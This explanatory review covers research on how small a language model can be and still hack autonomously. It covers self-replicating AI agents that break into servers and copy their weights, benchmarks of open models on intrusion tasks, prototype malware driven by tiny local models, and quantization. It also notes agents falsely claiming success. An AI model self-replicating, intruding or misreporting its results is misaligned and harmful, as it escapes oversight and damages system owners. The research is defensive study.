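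Air and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other work shows hacking skills improving independently. That is a fair defence of a study of replication, but the paper is much weaker evidence of how small a model can be and still hack, because the 58% and 81% root-access rates come from about the easiest version of the task. On the other hand, the success rates might have been higher if the team had retrained a model or adapted a harness to the attack.

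Experts who spoke to Live Science objected more to how dramatic the findings sounded than to the findings themselves. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described the attack as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who heads innovation at HIM Business School, called it "a worm with a planner attached". Watkins also said that a full language model is much harder to copy than an ordinary worm, and the article adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. The Palisade paper also lists large transfers among the signs defenders could look for. The size objection is strongest for the commercial models Watkins had in mind, and weaker for a model whose files take up 55.6 GB or less.

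Palisade built a public simulator that uses the measured speeds and success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, agents running on Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The Decoder reports that the researchers call this an upper limit, because a real agent would have to find machines with powerful enough GPUs, and strong defences would stop most of its attempts.

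Anthropic's later experiment drew harsher criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread and that the devices required no login. Nolan quotes him as writing, "The experiment was engineered to succeed." The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records another complaint, that the model controlling the attack ran elsewhere. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman had themselves described the results as an upper bound. They had also written that they did not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

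Only some of these objections apply to Palisade's experiment. Its agents also had instructions to copy themselves, and its test software launched most of the later stages. But the agents did have to break in, and the open-weight models ran on the machine that launched the attack. In the four-machine chain, each new copy ran on the server the previous copy had captured and directed the next break-in from there.

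## Tests that compare open models of different sizes on hacking tasks

Palisade's results suggest that total parameter count is a poor guide to what a model can do, but the open models it tested came from two generations and used two different harnesses. Isolating the effect of size would require testing models that differ only in size on the same tasks with the same software. Published studies only approximate this, and most keep the tasks and software the same but compare models from different companies and years.

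### Six models against a practice website

*Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026), published through the security company TrustedSec, tested six open-weight models on the same eight challenges. Each model attempted each challenge 100 times, for a total of 4,800 runs. The target was Juice Shop, an imitation online shop full of deliberate flaws that is used for security training. The challenges included getting past the login page, downloading restricted files and viewing another customer's basket. Each model had one tool for sending web requests and another for encoding text. Each attempt was limited to five to ten turns.

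| Model | Parameters | Successful runs out of 800 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 788 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 780 | 97.5% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 24 billion | 765 | 95.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | about 87 billion (mixture-of-experts) | 736 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 692 | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 683 | 85.4% |

The smallest model scored higher than a model more than three times its size, and the second largest scored lowest. Qwen3.5 27B beat Qwen3 32B, an earlier model from the same company with five billion more parameters, by 12 percentage points.

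This doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because five of the six models have between 24 and 32 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show much about the effect of size. The challenges were also easy enough for three models to succeed more than 95% of the time, so a harder test might have produced different gaps between the models.

The average scores also depend heavily on a few challenges. Qwen3-Coder failed 108 of its 800 runs, and 106 of those failures were on two challenges, the one about another customer's basket and one about a restricted file. McGrath writes that the restricted file required a specific trick that a model had to know already, because it couldn't discover it by trial and error. A hundred attempts per challenge measure the success rate on each one precisely, but with only eight challenges, not knowing one trick can move a model several places down the table.

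McGrath had also dropped three smaller models, with 3, 14 and 20 billion parameters, because they often failed to write tool calls in a form that the software could carry out. Counting those failures might have shown a sharp jump in success somewhere above 20 billion parameters, but formatting errors would have caused part of that jump. The 20-billion-parameter model was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to use tools, so the problem may have been a mismatch with McGrath's very simple harness.

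McGrath ran the models with Ollama but doesn't state their precision. Ollama usually downloads versions quantized to about 4 bits by default, so the models probably weren't running at full precision.

### A wider range of sizes

*Let It Hack* (Lewis and Kanta, 2026) included much smaller models. The University of Portsmouth researchers selected 16 open models, with listed sizes from 2 to 70 billion parameters, to attack Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine for students. The software took each model through scanning, choosing a weakness and exploiting it, without human intervention after launch. The researchers did not tell the models which tools to use or which flaws to try, and allowed up to three attempts at exploitation.

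Lewis and Kanta report that Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters carried out several real exploits. So a 14-billion-parameter model can exploit known flaws without human direction, at least on a machine built to be easy to attack. The paper lists Mixtral 8x22B at 22 billion parameters and Llama 4 16x17B at 17 billion, but these are mixture-of-experts models with totals of about 141 and 109 billion.

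*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) also tests a 14-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and three closed models attacked the same machine in a total of 400 runs. The models' first successful exploits came between the fourth and sixth steps on average, with Qwen about one and a half steps behind Claude and Gemini. These step counts don't measure reliability, and the closed models' overall success rates are hard to compare because an overloaded service cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs.

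The best evidence that more parameters help comes from an earlier study by Kong and colleagues, which Lewis and Kanta summarise. With one harness, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters solved 69% of a set of penetration-testing tasks, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion solved 60%. With another, they solved 40% and 35%. Having nearly six times as many parameters added only 5 to 9 percentage points, a smaller difference than changing the harness made. The smaller model was released later, so the comparison may understate the effect of size.

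When open models come from different companies, their ranking by score can be the exact reverse of their ranking by size. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran several open models on CVE-Bench, which uses published flaws in web applications, and on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks.

| Model | Total parameters | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | at most 117 billion | 42.2% | 49.5% |
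| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 671 billion | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 50.5% | 40.0% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss has less than a fifth as many parameters as the three DeepSeek models, but it beat them all on both tests. The two versions of DeepSeek R1 are the same size, but the later one scored more than twice as high on Cybench.

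Success doesn't rise smoothly with model size in these studies. More parameters seem to help modestly when models are otherwise similar, but differences in training often hide the effect. There could still be a size below 14 billion parameters at which models can't do the task at all.

### Knowing the attack and carrying it out

The Toronto worm usually failed after it had found the right weakness and picked a suitable technique. Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, found the same pattern with other models in *Watching Agents Work*, presented at the BSides Las Vegas conference in 2026. Koyalwar tested open and closed models on 54 websites without giving them source code or hints, and read the logs of 54 failed runs by hand. In 46 of them, the model had attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. Only one was a true failure to find the flaw.

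Some of the mistakes were small. One model worked out the whole attack but failed because one character was badly encoded. Another read the correct server name in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. A third named the right technique three times over forty turns but did something else each time.

McGrath saw this in smaller models too. Qwen3-Coder could explain how to view another customer's basket but kept requesting its own. Qwen3 32B often repeated an input the site had already rejected. The gap was largest in three tasks that required extracting data from a database piece by piece, all of which McGrath later removed from the benchmark. Qwen3.5 27B reliably used the same general kind of flaw to get past the login page, but it failed all 256 attempts at extraction.

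McGrath concludes that none of the models could sustain a strategy over ten or more dependent steps. This conclusion is broader than the extraction data support, because all 256 attempts came from one model. McGrath suspects that the harness, which had no memory management, also contributed to the failures. Claude Code solved all the challenges in under ten minutes, but it had both a stronger model and much better software, so its success doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

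These failures matter for the minimum size because small errors add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish about 67% of attacks (0.98²⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 36%. A short test could easily miss that three-point difference, so two models can look equally good on single-step tasks and perform very differently in a real intrusion. The figures are only an illustration, because real agents do recover from some mistakes.

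Koyalwar warns that not every such failure shows a lack of ability. A model that can carry out the attack may still fail on a particular attempt or run out of turns. Two methods of separating these explanations gave results that differed about fivefold.

In the same experiment, four open models together solved 52 of the 54 targets, and the closed models, all from Anthropic, together solved 48. Koyalwar doesn't claim that the open models were better, because changes to the harness alone moved the results by more than four targets. In one model family, a smaller model solved 32 targets and a larger one solved 26. Koyalwar takes this as a sign that better training will matter more than scale, but a gap of six targets could easily be chance.

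### How far open models trail the frontier

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that open models lag behind closed ones on hacking tasks. It measures the gap by matching an open model with a closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

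The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

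CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, fitted so that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

This lets CAISI place models on one scale even when it gave them partly different tests. On its charts, a 400-point rise multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model with a 50% chance at some task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. By this measure, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter, apparently the precision its developer uses for customers.

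Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went further a few weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. TechInformed points out that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half of the work.

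The gap was wider on a test of building attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, where the most capable models ran arbitrary code in 20 of 41 tasks on average and Kimi K3 did so in none. Both institutes tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off. Koyalwar could not test Anthropic's strongest models because they refused the tasks, which may partly explain why that study found no gap.

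The newest test is of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot published in November 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it matches Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, so the gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same while both have improved. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Neither could break into the hardest network, which had no planted route in, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run.

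Moonshot had said it deliberately reduced this model's ability to carry out attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If so, the model still matched June's best closed models even after the reduction.

The estimate that open models are four to seven months behind applies to models that need one or more data-centre servers. According to Scientific American, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment. At 4 bits each, those parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A model that fits on one GPU is probably further behind on these networks, but the official results don't show by how much.

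### When a model already knows the target

Before running the benchmark, McGrath asked each of the six models about Juice Shop, and all of them identified it and listed its typical flaws. Metasploitable 2, the Portsmouth target, has been public since 2012, and instructions for breaking into it are widely available online. A model trained on those instructions may succeed by reproducing them, and would then do worse against an unfamiliar system. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes the general point that language models perform best on material resembling their training data.

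Memorised solutions can make size look more useful than it is, because larger models can usually memorise more. They can also make size look less useful than it is, if a newer small model was trained on more published solutions than an older large one.

One way to keep models from relying on memorized flaws is to test them only on flaws disclosed after their training ended. AI Beat (2026) describes N-Day-Bench, which does this with recent security advisories. In its April 2026 run, the open model GLM-5.1 scored 80.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.0, so memory of old flaws probably doesn't explain why the best open models score so well. Another way is to keep the test private. In its tests of ordinary programming, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on a well-known public benchmark and by 36 on a private one. Its gap with Claude Opus 4.8 grew less, from 12 points to 19. The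 two benchmarks involve different work, so leaked answers are only one possible explanation for the wider gaps.

Koyalwar thinks the high scores come more from real progress than from memorisation, partly because each website in the experiment generated a new flag every time it started. A model therefore couldn't recite a memorised flag, though it could still remember where the flaw was if someone had published that.

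Success is also hard to score. About half of Koyalwar's successful runs departed from the intended route, and in six challenges models got the flag without any exploit. One of McGrath's challenges was meant to require cracking a secret key, but in 98% of the successes the model logged in another way on the first turn and never touched the key. Agents' own reports of success are no more reliable. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) audited the full records of penetration-testing agents and found that they sometimes declared success after guessing or misreading what they saw. The best combination of model and harness in that study solved half of the tasks within three attempts.

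### From a single task to a campaign

Even a fair score on an isolated task doesn't measure most of what an intrusion requires. An attacker has to find a target, get in, look around, move to other machines and keep track of everything learned on the way. *PACEbench* (2025) found that the best models could start a chain of linked attacks but not finish it. Open models did worse than closed ones, which the paper attributes to their context being too short to keep track of a long attack.

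The strongest models have since completed such chains in simulated networks, but the evidence for smaller ones still comes mainly from short tasks. The models in McGrath's benchmark took 1.7 to 3.3 turns per challenge on average, and the most verbose used about 17,000 tokens. AISI allowed nearly 6,000 times as many, up to 100 million tokens, for each attempt at The Last Ones. That network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

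## Models of eight billion parameters and fewer

The 14-billion-parameter model in Lewis and Kanta's study could still exploit known flaws in the practice machine Metasploitable 2. Researchers at the University of Virginia attacked the same machine with a model a little over half that size. It gained root access through only two services, and ordinary software may have been responsible for both successes. Tests of even smaller models have mostly used easier or more artificial tasks, such as moves in a simulated network, beginner puzzles and short programs.

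### An 8B model against a practice machine

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) considers remote access trojans, which are programs that hide on a victim's computer and let an attacker control it from elsewhere. A person normally has to choose the commands, and the researchers wanted to know whether a small model on the victim's computer could do this instead. They tested how well an 8-billion-parameter model chose its own steps, but they ran it on the attacker's side of an isolated test network and did not build a trojan. The model ran on ordinary hardware with no cloud service.

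The harness, which the team calls a controller, carried out many of the steps itself. It scanned the target, listed the services running there and ranked them by how promising they looked. The model then proposed a command for each service. The controller blocked commands with obvious mistakes, ran the others and sent back the output. The model could try again a limited number of times. A task counted as a success only if the output proved that the agent had a working command line on the target.

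In three runs of about four minutes each, the agent attempted 55 of these tasks and completed 6, or 10.9%. It got into the same two services every time, a file-transfer server and a port that gives a root command line to anyone who connects. In both cases the scan pointed to a single obvious action. The agent failed on everything else, including the databases, remote-login services and web servers, where it had to work out the right action for itself.

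This pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second and third runs had 17 services each, which makes 136 possible pairs. If the two successes in each run had fallen at random, both runs would have matched the first run's pair about once in 18,500 times.

### What the controller might have done alone

The ranking makes it unclear whether the model contributed anything to the six successes. The researchers wrote the ranking rules by hand, and those rules put the open root command line at the top of the list. They did not test a version without the model, in which the controller would work down the list using a fixed tool for each kind of service. You et al. acknowledge that such a program would plausibly have got into the same two services.

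The experiment still meets the definition of an autonomous intrusion, because nobody chose the steps after launch. But only the other 49 tasks required the model to adapt, and it completed none of them.

The model may also have memorized the answers, especially since its developer had tuned it for security work. You et al. point out that this is more a reason to discount the model's successes than to excuse its failures. The model had probably been trained on walkthroughs for these services, yet it still couldn't break into most of them.

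The paper by You and colleagues claims that a small local model can go through the cycle of observing, deciding and acting without a person or a cloud service. It carefully avoids claiming that the model can do this well enough to be an effective attacker. The results support the paper's claim, although a model can complete the cycle without making a single useful decision.

The Virginia team also concludes that the main limit was the model's reasoning, not the software around it. Guan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the Toronto worm, whose model was probably several times larger. Both could be right, since better software only helps a model that can use it. But the Virginia team tested only one model, so its results don't show whether 8-billion-parameter models in general share this weakness.

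You and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that one success in ten is enough for software that costs almost nothing to rerun. That would be true if the failures were random, but running this agent again on the same machine would probably just open the same two services. Running it on thousands of machines would find the ones with an equally obvious opening, though an ordinary script could find those too.

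### A 7B model in a simulated network

A model with 7 billion parameters did much better in a simulation. In *Hackphyr*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) retrained an open model called Zephyr to play the attacker in NetSecGame, which simulates a company network. The attacker starts with control of one computer and has to find particular data on another machine and send it to a server on the internet. *Hackphyr* used three network layouts. The small and medium ones take at least five moves to win. The large one takes at least eight because the data is behind an extra group of servers. A game could last at most 100 moves.

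Each cell of the table gives the win rate without a defender, followed by the win rate with one.

| Player | Small layout | Medium layout | Large layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% / 83% | 100% / 53% | 82% / 36% |
| Hackphyr (Zephyr 7B, retrained) | 94% / 60% | 89% / 44% | 50% / 23% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% / 20% | 30% / 17% | 10% / 7% |
| Random moves | 41% / 4% | 31% / 3% | 5% / 0.1% |
| Zephyr 7B, not retrained | 30% / 3% | 24% / 3% | 2% / 0.6% |

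Without a defender, the original Zephyr did worse than a program that chose its moves at random, while the retrained version, Hackphyr, beat GPT-3.5-turbo on every layout. Some of Hackphyr's training examples came from GPT-4's games on the small layout, so its 94% there partly reflects practice. The other two layouts were new to it.

The simulated defender ended the game when it detected too much repetition. Against it, a simple learning program without a language model won 78% of games on the small layout and 71% on the medium one, more than Hackphyr did. That program had 50,000 practice games and network addresses that never changed, and it won no games on the large layout.

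These results also show that NetSecGame is much easier than a real intrusion. Random moves succeed two times in five in the game, but random commands would not be expected to break into a real network that often. The attacker in NetSecGame chooses from five kinds of move: scanning a network, listing a machine's services, exploiting a service, searching for data and copying the data out. It names the move and the machine, and the simulator carries out the move. Rigaki and colleagues set every valid move to succeed.

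Hackphyr therefore never wrote attack code. It also never had to interpret messy output from a real tool, because the simulator gave it a tidy list of everything it had discovered. Badly written attack code accounted for two in three of the Toronto worm's failed takeovers, a kind of failure that can't occur in NetSecGame. You et al. make the same criticism of simulations to explain why their agent ran real commands.

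Hackphyr is evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to put the steps of an attack in a sensible order, but not that it can carry out any of them. The Virginia experiment tested real commands with an off-the-shelf model that had not been trained for the task. Neither study tested whether a model trained for the task could carry out an attack with real commands.

Stratosphere IPS's own summary, *AI Attackers in Your Pocket*, describes Hackphyr's performance as close to GPT-4's. That is fair for the two simpler layouts without a defender, but on the large layout GPT-4 won 82% of games and Hackphyr won 50%. GPT-4 also dates from 2023 and is far behind the best current models. The abstract of the journal version, *Building Adaptative and Transparent Cyber Agents with Local Language Models* (2025), gives a better sense of the range, with win rates above 85% in simple scenarios without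 a defender and 23–50% in harder ones.

Other small models without special training have done just as badly as the original Zephyr. *DefenderBench* (2025) includes a test on a simulated network of 12 machines in a chain. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, captured all 12 in each of its five runs. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion, and Llama 3.2, with 1 billion, both scored 8.33%, which is one machine in 12. The paper reports that they generally failed to capture any further machines, so that one was apparently the machine they started on.

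### Beginner puzzles in less than 6 GB of memory

Nordio and Lotto set a memory limit of less than 6 GB to find out what a model could do on cheap hardware. Two of Google's Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, fitted within it at 4 bits per parameter. The names refer to their "effective" parameters, about 2 and 4 billion. Google excludes some large lookup tables from these counts, and the full totals are about 5 and 8 billion. The researchers ran both models on gaming graphics cards.

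| Method | E2B: tasks solved | E2B: tokens per task | E4B: tasks solved | E4B: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain attempt | 14% | 2,400 | 23% | 2,700 |
| One plain attempt, then splitting the work | 19% | 8,000 | 39% | 8,700 |
| Five plain attempts | 25% | 11,800 | 41% | 13,500 |

Each picoCTF task gives the agent a short description and a folder of files. Some tasks only require looking through the files, while others involve taking a program apart or exploiting a network flaw. A score of 23% therefore doesn't mean the model broke into 23% of the computers it attacked.

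In the second row of the table, the model first tried the task normally. If it gave up, the harness had it split the problem into parts and work on them separately. Nordio and Lotto did not use splitting from the start because the models tended to overcomplicate easy problems. For E4B, splitting worked almost as well as five plain attempts and used about a third fewer tokens. For E2B, it wasn't worthwhile, because two plain attempts solved 20% of the tasks with only 4,800 tokens. Splitting seems to help only fairly capable models, since the model still has to identify the parts and solve each one.

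The paper also states that splitting succeeded on tasks where repeated plain attempts failed. The published breakdown doesn't support this. In it, splitting solved 18.5% of tasks that the plain method missed, but the plain successes add up to 23%, the figure for a single attempt. The table compares splitting with five plain attempts, and the plain method does slightly better.

The results for repeated attempts also bear on the argument that cheap software can afford to fail often. If E4B had an independent 23% chance on every attempt at every task, five attempts would solve

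1 − 0.77⁵ = 73%

of the tasks. They solved 41%. For E2B the same calculation gives 53%, and the real figure was 25%. Retrying helped, but much less than it would have if failure were a matter of chance, because the models kept failing on the same tasks. Neither method solved 58% of the tasks with E4B or 78% with E2B.

These two models were also the best of a larger group. Nordio and Lotto dropped five others, including Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, because in preliminary tests they kept reasoning until they ran out of context. The researchers had stored those models at 4 bits too, which may have contributed to the problem. McGrath had to drop small models for a similar reason, so published success rates for models of this size are probably higher than a randomly chosen model would achieve.

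The harness let the models give up, and Nordio and Lotto wonder whether this made the models stop too early on hard problems. The scores may therefore understate what E2B and E4B could do.

### One step of an attack on a Windows PC

In 2025, the security company Dreadnode built a prototype that came closer to real malware, though it tested only one step of an attack. According to *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025), the program ran on the Windows computer it was attacking and chose its actions using Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on the same computer. The program's task was to find a badly configured service and use it to gain administrator rights.

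The prototype succeeded, and its developer concluded that malware of this kind is "fairly straightforward to implement". Clark adds that it needed some help. Much of the work went into preparing software and instructions that a fairly weak model could use, and the developer used a much stronger model to help with the instructions. Clark gives no success rate, so it isn't clear whether the model would usually succeed or needed many attempts.

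The task also didn't require breaking in, because the program was already running on the computer. It only had to raise its privileges there, using a kind of weakness that its developer had chosen in advance. In the Toronto experiment, the worm's model did better at raising privileges on Linux machines than at any other kind of attack.

Dreadnode suggested that an attacker might not need to bring a model, because some new laptops come with one. The prototype doesn't show that a laptop's built-in model could carry out the attack. The developer mentions using a gaming desktop, and Clark points out that most computers have neither a built-in model nor a chip powerful enough to run one.

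### Below two billion parameters

Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven even smaller models, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They were interested in models small enough for an attacker to put inside the malware itself. Each model had to write one of two short programs that an intruder might want after getting in, but did not have to break into anything. One program lists the contents of a computer's folders, which is harmless in itself, and the other is a backdoor, which lets the intruder back in later.

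This is the least demanding of the levels of task, writing a script on request. The researchers had each model write 100 programs for each combination of task, programming language and type of instructions, in ten batches of ten. From each batch they estimated how likely it was that at least one of *k* programs would work:

1 − C(10 − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(10, *k*)

Here *c* is the number of working programs in the batch, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If two programs in ten work, a single try has a 20% chance of success, but five tries have a 78% chance. Scores for five tries can therefore be high even when most of the programs don't work. Using this measure also requires a way to tell which program works, which the researchers' test software provided in this study.

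No model with fewer than 300 million parameters wrote a working program for either task. Models above that size sometimes wrote a working folder-listing program in Python. The 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 18 times in 100, the 500-million one 25 times and the 360-million one 14 times, differences that could be due to chance. The backdoor was much harder. Given only a basic description of the task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a working backdoor once in 100 tries, the 500-million one five times and the 360-million one never.

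Results improved when people worked out the plan and gave it to the model. Under the most favourable conditions, the largest model then had at least a 99% chance of producing a working program in five tries, for both tasks and in both languages tested. None of the seven models was reliable on both tasks in any other setting, and even this result depends on allowing five tries. In a less favourable setting, also with a plan, only 12% of the largest model's single attempts at a Python backdoor worked.

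The same plan made the smaller models worse. When asked to list folders in Python, the 500-million-parameter model's chance of succeeding within five tries fell from 81% to 20%, and the 360-million-parameter model's fell from 54% to zero. Hortea and colleagues suggest that following a plan is demanding, and that the smaller models couldn't turn the more abstract description into code. Similarly, splitting up the work helped the larger Gemma model but did little for the smaller one.

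An attack isn't autonomous if a person has to supply the plan. Hortea and colleagues conclude that models this small are not yet reliable enough to replace the handwritten logic in malware.

They also see a sharp improvement at around 1 to 2 billion parameters, which they take as a sign that offensive skills appear at smaller sizes than people had expected. They can't locate the jump precisely, because they tested no models between 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters and none above 1.5 billion. Training may also account for part of the difference, since the two largest models were built for programming and the 360-million-parameter one was a general model. All seven ran without quantization on a data-centre GPU, so they might do worse in the compressed form that an attacker would probably need.

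### Recovering from errors and planning ahead

An agent can recover from an error by correcting a faulty command or by abandoning an approach that will never work. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model could sometimes correct its code, and it repaired more of its programs with each round when the researchers' software returned the exact error message, for up to ten rounds. The 360- and 500-million-parameter models improved only slightly in Python and hardly at all in Lua, a less common language.

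The Virginia team's 8-billion-parameter model could not reliably abandon a failed approach. Even when the controller reported a failure, the model often proposed the same command again in different words. It also mistook some failures for progress, which gave it no reason to change course. These errors matter more in an intrusion than in a programming exercise because a real target rarely returns a message explaining what went wrong.

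Hackphyr had similar trouble, even though its simulator removed most of the technical difficulty. In the games it lost, it often kept listing services instead of exploiting one. Stratosphere IPS compares this to the human habit of falling back on a safe action when unsure. After Hackphyr proposed a move that the rules did not allow, its next move was also invalid 55% of the time.

Larger models also repeat failed actions. In McGrath's tests, the 32-billion-parameter model that did so still solved most of its short challenges, while the 8-billion-parameter model made progress only when its first approach was right or nearly right.

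Planning ahead is a separate problem, because a model can make valid moves that bring it no closer to its goal. In one version of the model that Rigaki and colleagues trained, the share of invalid moves fell from 44% to 18%. It still won none of its 150 games, because only 7% of its moves made any progress.

Hackphyr's win rate fell more on the large layout than the extra steps alone would seem to explain. It won 89% of games on the medium layout, which takes at least five moves, and 50% on the large layout, which takes at least eight. If winning on the medium layout meant getting five independent steps right, each step would have succeeded about 97.7% of the time, and eight such steps would all succeed 83% of the time (0.977⁸). This estimate is crude, since the agent had up to 100 moves and could make mistakes along the way, but it suggests that each step was also harder on the unfamiliar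 large layout. GPT-4's win rate fell only from 100% to 82%.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model shows the same weakness. Given a complete plan written by a human, it had a 90% chance of successfully writing a backdoor in Lua within five tries. When it had to build the program over several exchanges, its success rate fell to zero. It usually followed the plan almost to the end but failed to produce a working final program. The smaller models typically lost track of the plan between the second and fourth exchange.

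As models get smaller, they seem to keep some ability to recognise a promising target after they lose the ability to act on it. The Virginia model often identified a service as important but chose the wrong action for it, as larger models also do. You et al. consider error recovery the ability that defenders should watch most closely, because an attacker would have to improve it first. Until error recovery improves, the repeated failures are also fairly easy to detect.

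## What quantization does to agents

Estimates of the memory a small model needs often assume 4 bits per parameter, even when the experiment behind them ran at a higher precision. For example, whether Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model could copy itself on a gaming card depends on how well a quantized version works.

The studies that compare precisions test agents on customer service, programming, simple tool use and reproducing known software crashes, but none measures intrusion. The Toronto worm did run on a quantized model, so quantization doesn't rule out an attack. But Guan and colleagues reported no results for the same model at full precision, so their experiment doesn't show how quantization affected its performance.

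### How rounding causes errors

A parameter is a number such as 0.1, and quantization replaces it with the nearest value on a short list. The list has 256 values at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits and only four at 2 bits. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, give the basic operation as

stored integer = round((parameter − offset) ÷ scale),

where the offset and scale fit the list to the range of the original numbers. Suppose the parameters lie between −1 and 1 and the values on the list are evenly spaced. A parameter of 0.1 then becomes 0.098 at 8 bits, 0.067 at 4 bits and 0.333 at 2 bits. Each bit removed roughly doubles the typical error.

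Practical methods do better than this, partly because they give each small group of parameters its own scale. An unusually large number then widens the gaps between available values only within its own group. The remaining errors slightly change the model's scores for each possible next token.

A small change in the scores makes no difference if the best token leads by a wide margin, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* to explain why quantization harms some models and not others. On their account, quantization mostly makes a model repeat mistakes that it already made occasionally. They couldn't test the explanation directly because their logs didn't record the scores, but their results fit it well.

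### How a test score can hide the damage

Jang and colleagues tested agents on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the agent talks with a simulated customer and calls tools, for instance to look up an account. They tested ten pairs of model and setting, drawn from six open-weight models and two settings, a shop and a telephone company. They ran each pair for 456 episodes at each of 16, 8 and 4 bits. The model playing the customer always ran at full precision.

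Going from 16 to 4 bits didn't significantly change the final score in any of the ten pairs. But in the logs for one pair, where Gemma-4-31B worked for the telephone company, the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The table shows all six models in that setting.

| Model | Score, 16 bits | Score, 4 bits | Calls to unavailable tools, 16 bits | Calls to unavailable tools, 4 bits |
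|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.51% | 38.26% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.26% | 23.05% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.26% | 1.21% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.61% | 0.43% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.26% |

Almost all the unavailable tools were real tools that only the customer could use, such as a check of the phone's network status. The agent tried to operate the customer's phone when it should have asked the customer to do it. The full-precision model made this mistake 649 times and the 4-bit model 1,646 times. All but three of those 1,646 calls named tools that the full-precision model had also wrongly tried to use.

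The score barely moved because τ²-bench allows an agent up to ten failed calls before ending the episode. Gemma-4-31B's failed calls rose from 1.45 to 3.64 per episode, which was usually well within the limit. Its recovery rate after a failure was 55% at both precisions.

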